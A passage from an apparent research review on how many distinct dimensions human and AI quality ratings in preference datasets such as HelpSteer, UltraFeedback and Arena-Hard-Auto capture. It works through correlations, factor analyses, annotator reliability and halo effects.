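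The correlations with helpfulness do put limits on the missing values. If two attributes correlate with helpfulness at a and b, the correlation between them must lie within

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For correctness and coherence in HelpSteer2, this gives a range from 0.18 to 0.76. Coherence would be nearly a separate dimension at 0.18 but would clearly belong with correctness at 0.76. For complexity and verbosity, the range is −0.97 to 0.99, which includes almost every possible value.

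In the simplest two-cluster model, complexity and verbosity depend on one shared factor and are connected to helpfulness only through it. Their correlations with helpfulness should then be proportional to their loadings on that factor. In HelpSteer the two correlations are nearly equal, which fits a shared factor well. In HelpSteer2 the correlation for complexity is three times as large as the one for verbosity. Because a loading can't exceed 1, verbosity's loading could be at most about 0.33. The correlation between complexity and verbosity, which is the product of their loadings, would have the same limit.

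If the actual correlation is higher than the simple model predicts, the model is wrong and verbosity must have its own connection to quality, which could arise if annotators mark down padding. If the correlation is close to zero, there is no second cluster, only one factor and two standalone attributes.

The participation ratio is less sensitive to the missing value. The figures below cover three possible correlations between complexity and verbosity. The HelpSteer figures are based on the midpoints of the regression estimates and on the assumption that coherence is related to complexity and verbosity only through correctness. The HelpSteer2 figures are based on the assumption that all other attributes are related only through helpfulness.

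| Correlation of complexity with verbosity | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.74 | 3.18 |
| 0.5 | 2.60 | 2.99 |
| 0.8 | 2.40 | 2.73 |

The middle HelpSteer2 figure ranges from 2.75 to 3.13 as the correlation between correctness and coherence varies across its whole range. HelpSteer2's figure is higher than HelpSteer's, even though its helpfulness and correctness ratings are more strongly correlated, mostly because coherence is less correlated with both. This difference shouldn't count as much of a gain, because bunched scores and lower annotator agreement weaken coherence's correlations.

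### Creativity and humor in Open Assistant

Open Assistant is an older dataset with different attributes. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated its messages, including most of the assistant's replies (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). The volunteers used five-point scales for quality, creativity, humor, helpfulness, violence and rudeness.

Wang and colleagues calculated how creativity and humor relate to quality, the attribute they considered closest to HelpSteer's helpfulness. Creativity correlates with quality at 0.34 and humor at −0.10, so they explain about 12% and 1% of its variance. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that creativity and humor predict helpfulness poorly, and designed HelpSteer's attributes to predict it better. The weak correlations also matter for counting dimensions, because they mean that creativity and humor ratings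 contain information that quality ratings lack. Attributes chosen because they predict helpfulness are more likely to overlap with each other.

The table doesn't include the correlation between creativity and humor. If that correlation is between 0 and 0.5, the participation ratio for the three attributes is between 2.4 and 2.8 out of 3. The table also omits the correlation between quality and helpfulness, which would show whether volunteers distinguished between the two.

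### Scales designed to keep attributes apart

HelpSteer's attributes were meant to make up helpfulness together, so they overlap somewhat by design. Questionnaire designers, by contrast, usually try to make each attribute cover something different. The System Hallucination Scale, a questionnaire about how reliable a chatbot seems, is a useful comparison because its developers published the full correlation matrix.

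Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, had 193 people each talk to two of five commercial chatbots for 15 minutes. The participants asked questions whose answers they knew or could check, and trick questions about things like nonexistent people. After each conversation they rated ten statements, one positive and one negative for each of five attributes. A high score on deceptiveness means that errors were easy to recognize. The 386 completed questionnaires gave these correlations:

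| | Factual accuracy | Source reliability | Logical coherence | Deceptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source reliability | 0.72 | | | |
| Logical coherence | 0.68 | 0.61 | | |
| Deceptiveness | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.57 | |
| Responsiveness to guidance | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

The largest eigenvalue calculated from this table is 3.20, or 64% of the variance, and the next is 0.67. The participation ratio is 2.24. A one-factor model reproduces every correlation to within 0.08, with loadings from 0.60 for responsiveness to 0.84 for factual accuracy. The two correlations it underestimates most are accuracy with sources and deceptiveness with responsiveness, so there may be a weak second dimension that separates whether the content was right from how the chatbot behaved when it was wrong.

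Even a participation ratio of 2.24 is probably too high, because the two statements for each attribute don't agree perfectly. With the negative statements reverse-scored, the correlations within pairs range from 0.65 to 0.79. Correcting for this imperfect agreement raises the correlations between attributes to 0.51–0.84 and lowers the participation ratio to 1.81.

Müller and colleagues describe the five attributes as related but not redundant. They also point to differences in the attributes' averages. On a scale from −1 to 1, factual accuracy averaged 0.34 and deceptiveness 0.09. These differences can help a developer decide what to fix, but they aren't evidence of separate dimensions, because two attributes could correlate perfectly and still have different averages. Müller and colleagues have not yet done a confirmatory factor analysis, which would test the five-attribute structure directly.

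The most comparable pair of attributes in the two projects is factual accuracy and logical coherence, which correlate at 0.68 in the study by Müller and colleagues. HelpSteer's correctness and coherence correlate at an estimated 0.69 to 0.79. The difference is small, given that Müller and colleagues' questionnaire was designed to separate the attributes. The comparison is rough because their participants rated whole conversations, and because they used trick questions partly to make the scores vary more, which tends to strengthen correlations.

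In role-play dialogue, ratings of individual attributes correlate less strongly with ratings of overall quality. In Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, 38 people rated lines from a negotiation exercise, each in a scripted version and a version written by a language model. Across 874 ratings, overall quality had a rank correlation of 0.66 with how interesting the line was, 0.57 with how well it fit the context and 0.50 with how natural it sounded. These correlations are well below HelpSteer2's 0.94 for correctness, even though raters were told to consider their other answers when rating overall quality.

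The scales partly explain this. Raters had only two or three levels for each attribute except overall quality, and nearly every line got full marks for being understandable. The task matters too. A negotiation partner's line can hardly be incorrect in the way a summary can, so raters had to judge it on something else. The meaning of "overall quality" seems to depend on how the responses in a dataset can fail.

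The number of dimensions seems to depend more on the kind of attribute than on careful wording. The five attributes in the System Hallucination Scale are all aspects of reliability, and they have a lower participation ratio than HelpSteer's five, even though two of HelpSteer's, helpfulness and correctness, are near-duplicates. HelpSteer's ratio is higher because it also includes complexity and verbosity, which don't measure how good a response is.

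Factor analyses of longer lists of attributes have found more factors, but the evidence for them is weak. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) began with a pilot study of 30 attributes. Four factors had eigenvalues above 1, and the team named them task performance; communication style; interaction fluidity; and trust, ethics and safety. But some estimated correlations between factors were above 1.0, which is impossible for a real correlation and often means that a model has more factors than the data support.

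In the main study, 23,404 people compared pairs of chatbots on these four attributes. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all of them, while Grok 3 came second on task performance and eighth on communication style and interaction fluidity. So the rankings differed by attribute, although many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart.

*Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) reports five factors in 200 human ratings of AI-written feedback. Several of the rated attributes correlated positively. The eigenvalue-above-one rule gave different numbers of factors for the human ratings and a set of AI ratings, and the study used five for both, partly so that the two sets could be compared. It also used varimax rotation, which would hide any correlation between the factors.

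## How many dimensions do ratings written by AI models show?

AI raters, like human ones, tend to score a response similarly on several attributes. In the best-documented case, the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark, GPT-4o's judgments of correctness, completeness and style nearly coincide, conciseness is partly separate, and safety has very little in common with the other four. A literature search found no published correlation matrix, principal component analysis or factor analysis of the four attributes in UltraFeedback.

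### What separate scoring does in UltraFeedback

GPT-4 scored each UltraFeedback attribute in a separate prompt. The honesty prompt, for example, contained the instruction, all four responses and the scoring levels for honesty. GPT-4 had to give a short rationale and a score for each response. Cui and colleagues split the task this way to make it less ambiguous.

Scoring each attribute in a separate prompt probably limits the halo effect. When a language model writes several scores in one reply, each score depends partly on the text before it, so a harsh comment about honesty could lower the truthfulness score a few lines later. Separate prompts prevent this, but GPT-4 still processes the same response each time, and a feature that raises its score on one attribute may also raise its scores on others.

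A single published example suggests that a rater can mix up two attributes even when it scores them separately. The user asks for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D supplements. Falcon-40B answers in two sentences, recommending the morning or afternoon and a talk with a healthcare professional. GPT-4 gives this 3 out of 5 for instruction-following, partly because it "lacks detail". A longer answer gets 4, with a similar complaint, and the two longest get 5. But the user never asked for detail, and detail belongs under helpfulness in UltraFeedback's scoring levels. Showing the responses together may have contributed, since a short answer can look incomplete next to a long one.

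The closest thing to a published correlation is a count of disagreements in *Which Objectives Need a Dial* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026). The paper counts how often helpfulness favored one of two responses to the same prompt while another attribute favored the other. It excludes pairs that tied on either attribute. The table shows these results beside the correlations that Wang and colleagues published for HelpSteer.

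| Attribute compared with helpfulness | Pairs in conflict | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: correctness | 2.7% | 0.85 |
| HelpSteer: coherence | 6.7% | 0.63 |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 20.2% | 0.24 |
| HelpSteer: verbosity | 22.6% | 0.26 |
| UltraFeedback: instruction-following | 16.4% | not published |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 18.1% | not published |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 19.2% | not published |

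Two unrelated attributes would conflict in about half of the pairs, so all three UltraFeedback attributes clearly tend to rise and fall with helpfulness. The missing values in the last column can't be inferred by comparing the two datasets. In HelpSteer, complexity conflicts with helpfulness in only a fifth of pairs, even though the two correlate at just 0.24. Leaving out ties keeps the pairs with a clear difference on both attributes, and in many of those, one response may have failed at everything. The two datasets also have different raters, scales and probably rates of ties.

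UltraFeedback's attributes conflict with helpfulness far more often than HelpSteer's correctness does. Either GPT-4 distinguished more between the attributes, or scoring them in separate prompts added separate random errors. The counts can't show which, and they don't cover the other three pairs, including honesty and truthfulness, whose definitions overlap the most.

Tsoi and Dönmez also report correlations of 0.81 to 0.88 for the same three UltraFeedback pairs, but these are based on the reward model ArmoRM's scores for newly generated responses, not on GPT-4's ratings.

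Some projects select for disagreements between attributes. The UltraFeedback-P benchmark treats each attribute as a separate user who cares only about that quality. *CoPL* (2025) explains that the benchmark's creators removed the pairs on which all of these users agree. This filtering is sensible for testing personalized reward models, but it makes the attributes look more distinct than they are in the full dataset.

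### The overall score and the average

Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-4's overall score out of 10 and another on the average of the four attribute ratings, adding the same outside data to both. Across four test sets, the model trained on the average predicted human preferences correctly 71.0% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the model trained on the overall score. Most of the gap came from one test set, WebGPT, where the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%.

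Cui and colleagues suggest that the average of the four scores did better because scoring attributes separately is more precise, or because GPT-4 was more consistent when it saw all four responses together. Another possible reason is that averaging cancels some of the scores' random error. That would help even if all four scores measured the same thing, so the average's advantage isn't evidence of several dimensions.

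Some of the released overall scores were also wrong. In late 2023 the data company Argilla found that some poor responses had an overall score of 10 even though GPT-4's critique of them was scathing. Argilla's version of the dataset instead ranks responses by the average of the four attributes. Later work such as *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) uses the same average.

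### GPT-4o's judgments on five attributes

Arena-Hard-Auto has 500 difficult questions, and an AI judge compares each model's answer with a fixed baseline model's answer. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) changed the judge's instructions so that it gave separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before its overall verdict, all in one reply. Each verdict was one of five options, from much worse than the baseline to much better, which the team converted to a score from 1 to 5.

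Researchers collected 12,000 GPT-4o judgments for each attribute and ran a factor analysis on them, leaving out the overall verdict. They kept three factors, applied a varimax rotation, and named the factors quality, accuracy and brevity.

| Attribute | Quality | Accuracy | Brevity | Communality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.809 | 0.574 | 0.103 | 0.995 |
| Completeness | 0.839 | 0.359 | −0.308 | 0.928 |
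| Style | 0.805 | 0.332 | −0.327 | 0.866 |
| Conciseness | −0.103 | −0.023 | 0.598 | 0.369 |
| Safety | 0.097 | 0.179 | −0.020 | 0.041 |
| Share of total variance | 40.6% | 12.0% | 11.4% | 64.0% in all |

The three-factor result is unreliable because five attributes are too few to identify three factors (the model has −2 degrees of freedom). The communality of 0.995 for correctness is a typical symptom of this problem. It would mean that GPT-4o's correctness ratings contain almost no random error or variation specific to correctness, which is hard to believe of any rater. The team also kept every component with an eigenvalue above 0.75, a looser cutoff than the usual 1.

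The loadings are still useful, because multiplying them out gives the correlations that the paper doesn't print. For each pair of attributes, the calculation multiplies their loadings on each factor and adds up the three products:

| | Correctness | Completeness | Style | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.85 | | | |
| Style | 0.81 | 0.90 | | |
| Conciseness | −0.03 | −0.28 | −0.29 | |
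| Safety | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 | −0.03 |

Bartlett's test, which measures how far a correlation matrix is from one in which nothing correlates, provides a check on this table. Feuer and colleagues report a value of 39,502, and the recalculated table gives about 39,400 for a sample of 12,000, so its correlations must be close to the real ones. The match also means that the analysis used single judgments, not averages for each model.

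The eigenvalues of the recalculated table are about 2.82, 1.00, 0.93, 0.16 and 0.09, and the participation ratio is 2.54 out of 5. Correctness, completeness and style on their own have a participation ratio of 1.22 out of 3. Feuer and colleagues told GPT-4o not to mix the attributes and specified that completeness is irrelevant to correctness, but its verdicts on those two still correlated at 0.85.

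The eigenvalues also explain the third factor. The second and third components consist mostly of conciseness and safety, and each has an eigenvalue near 1 because these attributes are nearly unrelated to most of the others. Both components exceeded the cutoff of 0.75, so the analysis kept three factors. But factor analysis models only shared variance, and safety shares almost none. The third factor, "accuracy", therefore reflects correctness, completeness and style, which were already grouped together. All three load more heavily on quality than on accuracy.

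Two factors can reproduce all ten correlations to within 0.02. In the solution below, the rotation makes correctness load only on the first factor.

| Attribute | First factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.98 | 0 |
| Completeness | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Style | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Conciseness | −0.04 | −0.61 |
| Safety | 0.18 | 0 |

The first factor is overall quality. The second looks like elaboration, since GPT-4o rates a fuller answer as more complete, better written and less concise, but no more correct. A one-factor model can't capture this pattern, and its predictions for conciseness are off by more than 0.1. The two-factor model fits well, but that is weak evidence for these particular factors. The model has only one degree of freedom, and safety contributes so little that the result depends almost entirely on the other four attributes.

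Each verdict compares two answers to the same question, which makes these correlations more relevant to reward models than HelpSteer's pooled ones.

### Why safety stands apart

Safety has a communality of 0.041, so the three factors leave about 96% of its variance unexplained. Feuer and colleagues call this troubling and conclude that safety ratings measure something almost entirely independent of the other attributes.

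The safety score could also be measuring very little. The questions in Arena-Hard-Auto are mostly about topics like programming, mathematics, data analysis and business, where few answers are dangerous. Feuer and colleagues told the judge to call a tie when in doubt, and most models had nearly identical average safety scores. If most safety verdicts were ties and the rest were partly random, safety would have a low communality even if safe answers also tended to be good ones. The paper doesn't report the reliability of the safety verdicts, which is needed to decide between these explanations.

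In the same paper, Feuer and colleagues calculated each model's score on each attribute and correlated these with the models' overall scores, using four judges, including GPT-4o. The average correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. Across single judgments, by contrast, safety correlates at no more than 0.18 with any other attribute.

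These figures aren't strictly comparable, because only one involves the overall verdict, but averaging probably accounts for much of the gap. Averaging each model's ratings leaves mostly differences between models, and a weak model tends to do worse on everything. Human ratings show the same pattern. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), the correlation between one attribute and overall satisfaction was 0.669 across 776 conversations and 0.949 across the averages of seven models.

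### The correlations above 0.93

In a follow-up study, *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) report much stronger overlap between attributes. They used the same benchmark and the same five attributes with four other judges: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. Averaged over the judges, the rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of attributes. They call this "factor collapse" and describe the ratings as close to one-dimensional.

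How to interpret these correlations depends on whether they compare single responses or model averages, which the paper doesn't specify. Most of its analysis uses the judges' raw scores, which suggests single responses, but the size of the correlations suggests averages. Most of the ten pairs correlate above 0.93. That is at least six pairs, which require at least four attributes, so some of them must include conciseness, safety or both. In GPT-4o's single judgments, neither of these two attributes had a correlation stronger than 0.29 in either direction, and no pair went above 0.90. Different judges could account for some of this difference, but a jump this large is more typical of averaging.

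If the figures do compare averages, they are based on about a dozen models, ranging from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to versions of GPT-4. Almost any measure of quality would put OPT-125M near the bottom and GPT-4 near the top, so high correlations are unsurprising, and they are weak evidence of whether a judge can tell correctness from completeness in a single answer. The 0.93 figure is not a reliable estimate of the overlap between ratings of individual responses.

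The same paper also shows that aggregation can hide a weak relationship between a judge's attribute scores and its individual verdicts. Feuer and colleagues tested how well the five attribute scores predict the judge's overall verdict on the same answer. A linear formula explained 70% of the variance for GPT-4o-mini, but at most 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning turned off. After the benchmark's usual method had turned the verdicts into a ranking of models, a linear formula explained 99.8%.

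The study includes other measures of whether the attributes are distinct:

- **Cross-loadings.** An attribute cross-loads if it loads substantially on more than one factor. Feuer and colleagues found high cross-loadings for most judges, in similar patterns. They summarize them with a ratio that divides an attribute's loading on its own factor by its largest loading on any other. A ratio of 1 means no separation, and they treat 2 as strong separation.
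- **Heterotrait-monotrait ratio.** This divides the average correlation between questions scored on different attributes by the average correlation between questions scored on the same attribute. Values above 0.85 conventionally indicate that two attributes overlap too much.
- **Cronbach's alpha.** This measures whether scores on different questions agree with each other within one attribute.

Completeness, correctness and style each had an alpha of about 0.90 or more with all four judges, and moderate results on the two measures of separation. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the benchmark may be suitable for judging these attributes but that judges frequently confuse them. Alpha rises with the number of questions. With 500 questions, it reaches 0.90 when scores on different questions correlate at only 0.018 on average. An alpha of 0.90 therefore shows that a model's average score is stable,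 but scores for single answers can still be very noisy.

Safety did worse, with a lower alpha for some judges and many missing verdicts from GPT-3.5-Turbo. That model gave no usable safety verdict in 33.1% of cases, often writing "N/A", compared with 0.12% for correctness and completeness. The study records a missing verdict as "no preference", and a column in which a third of the entries are ties added this way will correlate weakly with the others. This supports the suspicion that some of safety's apparent independence in the 2024 data came from poor measurement, although GPT-4o may have skipped far fewer verdicts.

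The judges again scored all five attributes in one reply. To check whether this had caused the overlap, Feuer and colleagues had judges score correctness, conciseness and style one at a time. The scores changed a lot, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. The researchers take this as evidence that scoring the attributes together didn't cause the overlap.

That conclusion holds for rankings of models. If each attribute still ranks the models in much the same order, the attributes' rankings must also agree with each other about as much as before. But the correlations across individual responses could have dropped sharply without changing the rankings, and the study doesn't report them. The check also left out completeness and safety. A simple experiment with existing tools could compare individual-response correlations under joint and separate scoring, which would show whether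 UltraFeedback's more expensive procedure was worth it.

### People and AI models rating the same attributes

*DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a retitled version of *Dean of LLM Tutors*, offers a more direct comparison. It studies AI-written feedback to students and defines 16 attributes: six for content (such as specificity and clarity), seven for educational effectiveness, and three for types of hallucination. Three researchers rated 200 pieces of feedback. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on some of those ratings and used it to rate 2,000 pieces.

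The attributes were more strongly correlated in the human ratings than in the AI ratings, where most pairs had correlations near zero. The eigenvalue-above-one rule gave four factors for the human ratings and six for the AI ratings. Qian and colleagues attribute the human pattern to the halo effect, and say that the AI model applied the attributes more mechanically. They see this as an advantage for checking feedback before students read it, because a pleasant tone is less likely to hide a factual error.

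The AI model rated all 16 attributes in one reply, so scoring attributes together doesn't always make them correlate. But there are several reasons to doubt that the model was better at telling the attributes apart.

The biggest problem is that the AI model gave nearly everything top marks for content. Each of the ten tutor models averaged between 91 and 99 out of 100 for content, and attributes that barely vary can't correlate much. The human ratings varied more. A failed version of the AI reviewer matched 67.5% of the human content ratings in the test set, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of exactly 0, which is what a rater who always gives the same score would get. About a third of the human content ratings must therefore have differed from the most common score.

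Random error may also have weakened the AI correlations. The fine-tuned model's kappa with the human ratings on content was 0.315, compared with an average of 0.485 for the human coders. The two groups also rated different material. The human sample came from eight tutor models responding to synthetic student work, and the AI sample from ten models responding to both real and synthetic work.

The factor counts add little evidence about how many qualities the AI model distinguished. With 16 unrelated attributes, the eigenvalue-above-one rule would give about eight factors by chance, so a count of six doesn't mean that the model distinguished six qualities.

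Some attributes overlapped in both the human and the AI ratings. Feedback that contradicted the student's work also tended to contradict known facts, and these two types of hallucination loaded on the same factor in both datasets. Motivational tone and the naming of specific strengths also loaded together in both. The hallucination result is not fully independent evidence, because the human coders could consult an AI model's suggested labels.

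*Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025) found the opposite difference between people and AI models when both rated statements for truthfulness and several other attributes. Truthfulness correlated with accuracy, which means nearly the same thing, at 0.92 for the AI raters and 0.71 for the human ones. Its correlation with the speaker's trustworthiness was about equal for both (0.68 and 0.67), and its correlation with comprehensibility was lower for the AI raters (0.20, against 0.32). A general halo effect would have raised all of these correlations, so the AI raters may have followed the meanings of the words more consistently.

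The choice of attributes seems to matter at least as much as the kind of rater. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) had GPT-4o rate what surgical trainers say to trainees on six attributes, including encouragement, urgency and actionability. The average absolute correlation between attributes was only 0.26, and the strongest was 0.63, between urgency and actionability. These figures imply a participation ratio between 3.3 and 4.3 out of 6. GPT-4o is also the rater whose verdicts on correctness, completeness and style nearly coincided. A surgeon who shouts "stop" is urgent but not encouraging, whereas an assistant's answer that gets the main point wrong is usually incomplete too.

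## Do the attributes overlap because of the responses or because of the raters?

The responses and the raters both contribute, but for helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2, the errors of individual annotators can explain only a small part of the overlap. Under a simple model of rating error, the parts of the two scores that annotators agree on still correlate at 0.92 or more. Impressions that all raters share are harder to rule out as a cause, and AI judges seem to share many of their errors.

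### What raises and lowers a correlation

Real differences between responses raise the correlation between two attributes, since a weak answer tends to be weak in several ways. The halo effect also raises it, for example when an annotator who likes a response's confident tone scores both its accuracy and its clarity too high. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites psychological research on halo in human ratings (Thorndike, 1920; Cooper, 1981) as a reason to have AI judges score one attribute at a time.

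Random rating error lowers the correlation between attributes. For example, an inattentive annotator might give a response 2 for coherence instead of 4. Such errors are unrelated to how helpful the response is, so they weaken the correlation between coherence and helpfulness scores. Correlations are also lower when an attribute varies little (range restriction), because rating errors then make up a larger share of the differences between scores.

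A correlation of 0.5 could therefore be a strong relationship understated because of noise or a weak one inflated by halo. To tell these apart, an analyst needs to know how much raters disagree.

### How closely HelpSteer2's annotators agreed

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements much more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. They report kappa for the initial annotations, for those collected after the team clarified its guidelines and tightened quality control, and for the final dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, a study of how reward models select training data, estimated reliability separately by comparing each annotator with the others.

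| Attribute | Kappa, initial | Kappa, improved | Kappa, final | Single-rater reliability, *Poolwise* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 0.62 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.63 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.26 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.31 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.44 |

Kappa seems to be a reasonable stand-in here for reliability, the share of a rating's variance that would recur with comparable raters. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski count only the three annotators kept for each response, they get a single-rater reliability of 0.78 for helpfulness, close to the final kappa of 0.791.

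Filtering inflated both figures, because HelpSteer2 kept the three annotations that agreed best. Comparing one annotator with the others gives 0.62, and an estimate over all raters gives 0.48. A new annotator would probably agree with the existing ones less than the final kappa indicates.

The last filtering step also offers some evidence of shared errors. It removed prompts based only on disagreement about helpfulness, yet kappa rose almost as much for correctness (0.078) as for helpfulness (0.085). Kappa rose by 0.041 for coherence and by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. So annotators who disagreed about a response's helpfulness usually also disagreed about its correctness.

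A single mistake by an annotator can affect two ratings without halo in the strict sense. Suppose a response gives the wrong year for a battle. An annotator who doesn't check the year might miss the error and score the response 4 for both correctness and helpfulness, while one who checks might give it 1 for both.

### Why coherence has low agreement

Coherence has a much lower kappa than helpfulness, which might suggest that annotators found it harder to judge. A calculation from the published figures points to a different reason. The typical size of the error in a rating is its standard deviation times √(1 − reliability). HelpSteer2's published scores average three annotators, so this calculation needs the reliability of the average, which the Spearman-Brown formula provides:

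reliability of an average of n raters = n × reliability of one / (1 + (n − 1) × reliability of one)

With the final kappas, the formula gives reliabilities of 0.92 for helpfulness, 0.92 for correctness and 0.69 for coherence. The typical error is 0.36 points for each. Annotators were about as precise on coherence as on helpfulness, but the responses differed less in coherence (a standard deviation of 0.65, compared with 1.27 for helpfulness), so errors of the same size lower its reliability more. The *Poolwise* reliabilities give larger errors, but the error for coherence is still no larger than the error for helpfulness. The top of the scale may also hide some uncertainty, because two annotators who both give a 4 can't show any disagreement about how coherent the response is.

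Coherence's correlation with helpfulness fell from 0.63 in HelpSteer to 0.50 in HelpSteer2, and range restriction also explains part of this drop. If coherence had varied as much in HelpSteer2 as in HelpSteer, with its slope and the scatter around it unchanged, the HelpSteer2 correlation would have been 0.56, and about half the drop would disappear.

### Correcting the correlations for rating error

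Random error adds variance to each rating without adding anything to what the two ratings have in common. The standard correction reverses this:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

For coherence and helpfulness, the correction gives 0.498 / √(0.69 × 0.92), or 0.62. The table shows all four published correlations corrected this way, once with the final kappas and once with the *Poolwise* reliabilities, both stepped up to three raters.

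| Attribute | Observed correlation with helpfulness | Corrected, final kappas | Corrected, *Poolwise* reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Complexity | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Verbosity | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

A true correlation can't exceed 1, so one of the assumptions behind the values for correctness must be wrong. The reliability estimates might be too low. The corrected value would fall to 1 if a single annotator had a reliability of about 0.85, but that is higher than even the filtered kappas. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski warn that their estimates describe the raters and not exactly the published label, which is the rounded average of the three annotations that agree most. Discarding outliers may make that label more reliable than an average of three random annotators, though probably not by enough to bring the corrected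 value down to 1.

The more likely culprit is the assumption that errors on the two attributes are unrelated. The same person scored both, and the filtering result above suggests that the errors coincide. A fuller model adds a term for this:

observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y) + error correlation × √((1 − reliability of x) × (1 − reliability of y))

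With the final kappas, the equation for helpfulness and correctness is 0.943 = 0.920 × underlying correlation + 0.080 × error correlation. Since neither correlation can be above 1, the error correlation must be at least 0.29 and the underlying correlation at least 0.94. With the *Poolwise* reliabilities, the minimums are 0.66 for the error correlation and 0.93 for the underlying correlation. If both attributes have the lowest reliability published for helpfulness, 0.48 for a single annotator, the underlying correlation is still at least 0.92.

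So annotators' errors on helpfulness and correctness overlap, possibly by a lot, but they aren't the main reason the averaged scores overlap, because averaging three people's ratings leaves too little individual error. The averaged scores overlap mainly because of what the annotators had in common, which includes real qualities of the responses and the overlapping definitions in the guidelines. It could also include a shared halo effect. If polished formatting makes every annotator more generous on both attributes, reliability statistics won't separate that generosity from real quality.

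Individual error could matter much more in the original HelpSteer, where each response had one annotator. If its annotators were as reliable as HelpSteer2's (0.62 and 0.63), the observed correlation of 0.85 would imply that errors on the two attributes correlate at 0.61 or higher, and that the underlying correlation could be as low as 0.76. These figures are rough because the reliabilities come from a different dataset.

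Shared error also makes the corrected correlation between coherence and helpfulness doubtful. If errors on these two attributes correlate as much as the minimum for correctness, the underlying correlation is 0.57 instead of 0.62 with the final kappas, and 0.47 instead of 0.76 with the *Poolwise* reliabilities. With the *Poolwise* reliabilities, random and shared error roughly cancel, so the uncorrected 0.50 is about right.

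A cleaner way to remove errors that affect an annotator's scores on both attributes is to correlate one annotator's correctness scores with a different annotator's helpfulness scores for the same responses. A careless reader's mistake would then affect only one of the two sets of scores. The published HelpSteer2 correlations all use averaged ratings, with the same people contributing to the averages for both attributes.

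### What belongs to the prompt

Some of the variation in ratings comes from the prompt. A question about quantum field theory will probably get a more complex answer than one about boiling eggs, whichever model writes it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used the training data of both HelpSteer datasets to estimate how much of each attribute's variance lies between prompts.

| Attribute | Between prompts, HelpSteer | Between prompts, HelpSteer2 |
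|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 24% | 2% |
| Correctness | 29% | 7% |
| Coherence | 30% | 8% |
| Complexity | 68% | 64% |
| Verbosity | 46% | 0% |

Most of HelpSteer2's pooled correlations with helpfulness can't differ much from the within-prompt correlations, which are what matter for reward models, because only 2% of the variance in helpfulness is between prompts. Calculated from the between-prompt shares of variance, the within-prompt correlation with helpfulness is 0.95 or more for correctness, between 0.48 and 0.57 for coherence, and about 0.06 for verbosity. Only complexity remains uncertain, with a range from 0.11 to 0.49, so the more complex answer to a prompt could be noticeably more helpful on average.

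Prompts matter surprisingly little for helpfulness in HelpSteer2, given that a hard question should lower both responses' scores. The rating procedure may be responsible, because annotators scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other and may have judged the worse response against the better one. This would push the scores apart and hide differences in difficulty between prompts. But Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 also differ in who wrote and who rated the responses, and that their study can't separate these explanations. For example, all of HelpSteer's responses came from one model, so a prompt that is too hard for that model will probably get four poor responses.

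The complexity ratings are only weak evidence of a rater effect. Their prompt share is 64%, while the *Poolwise* figures imply a reliability of 57% for an average of three raters. The prompt share can't exceed the reliability if errors on the two responses are independent. Errors could be correlated because the same annotators probably rated both responses, and someone who finds all technical language difficult would score both high. But the final kappas imply a reliability of 69%, which is consistent with independent errors.

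### Changing one attribute at a time

An experiment can separate the effects of responses and raters more directly than a correlation can. Hu, Gao and colleagues ran an early one in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024). They had GPT-4 damage each of 1,000 good texts, including summaries and paraphrases, in 18 ways, each aimed at one attribute. AI judges then scored the original and damaged versions on a range of attributes. Because the researchers knew what they had changed, a lower score on an unrelated attribute suggested that the overlap came from the judge rather than the text.

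In one example, the original text summarizes a conversation in which Josh asks Brian which tablet to buy. Deleting the summary's last sentence should lower informativeness but not grammaticality. Misspelling a few words should lower grammaticality and broader attributes that include it. Hu and colleagues found that judges, including GPT-4, the strongest they tried, confused attributes in these tests. In an earlier test, they noticed that GPT-3.5 sometimes mentioned other attributes when explaining a score.

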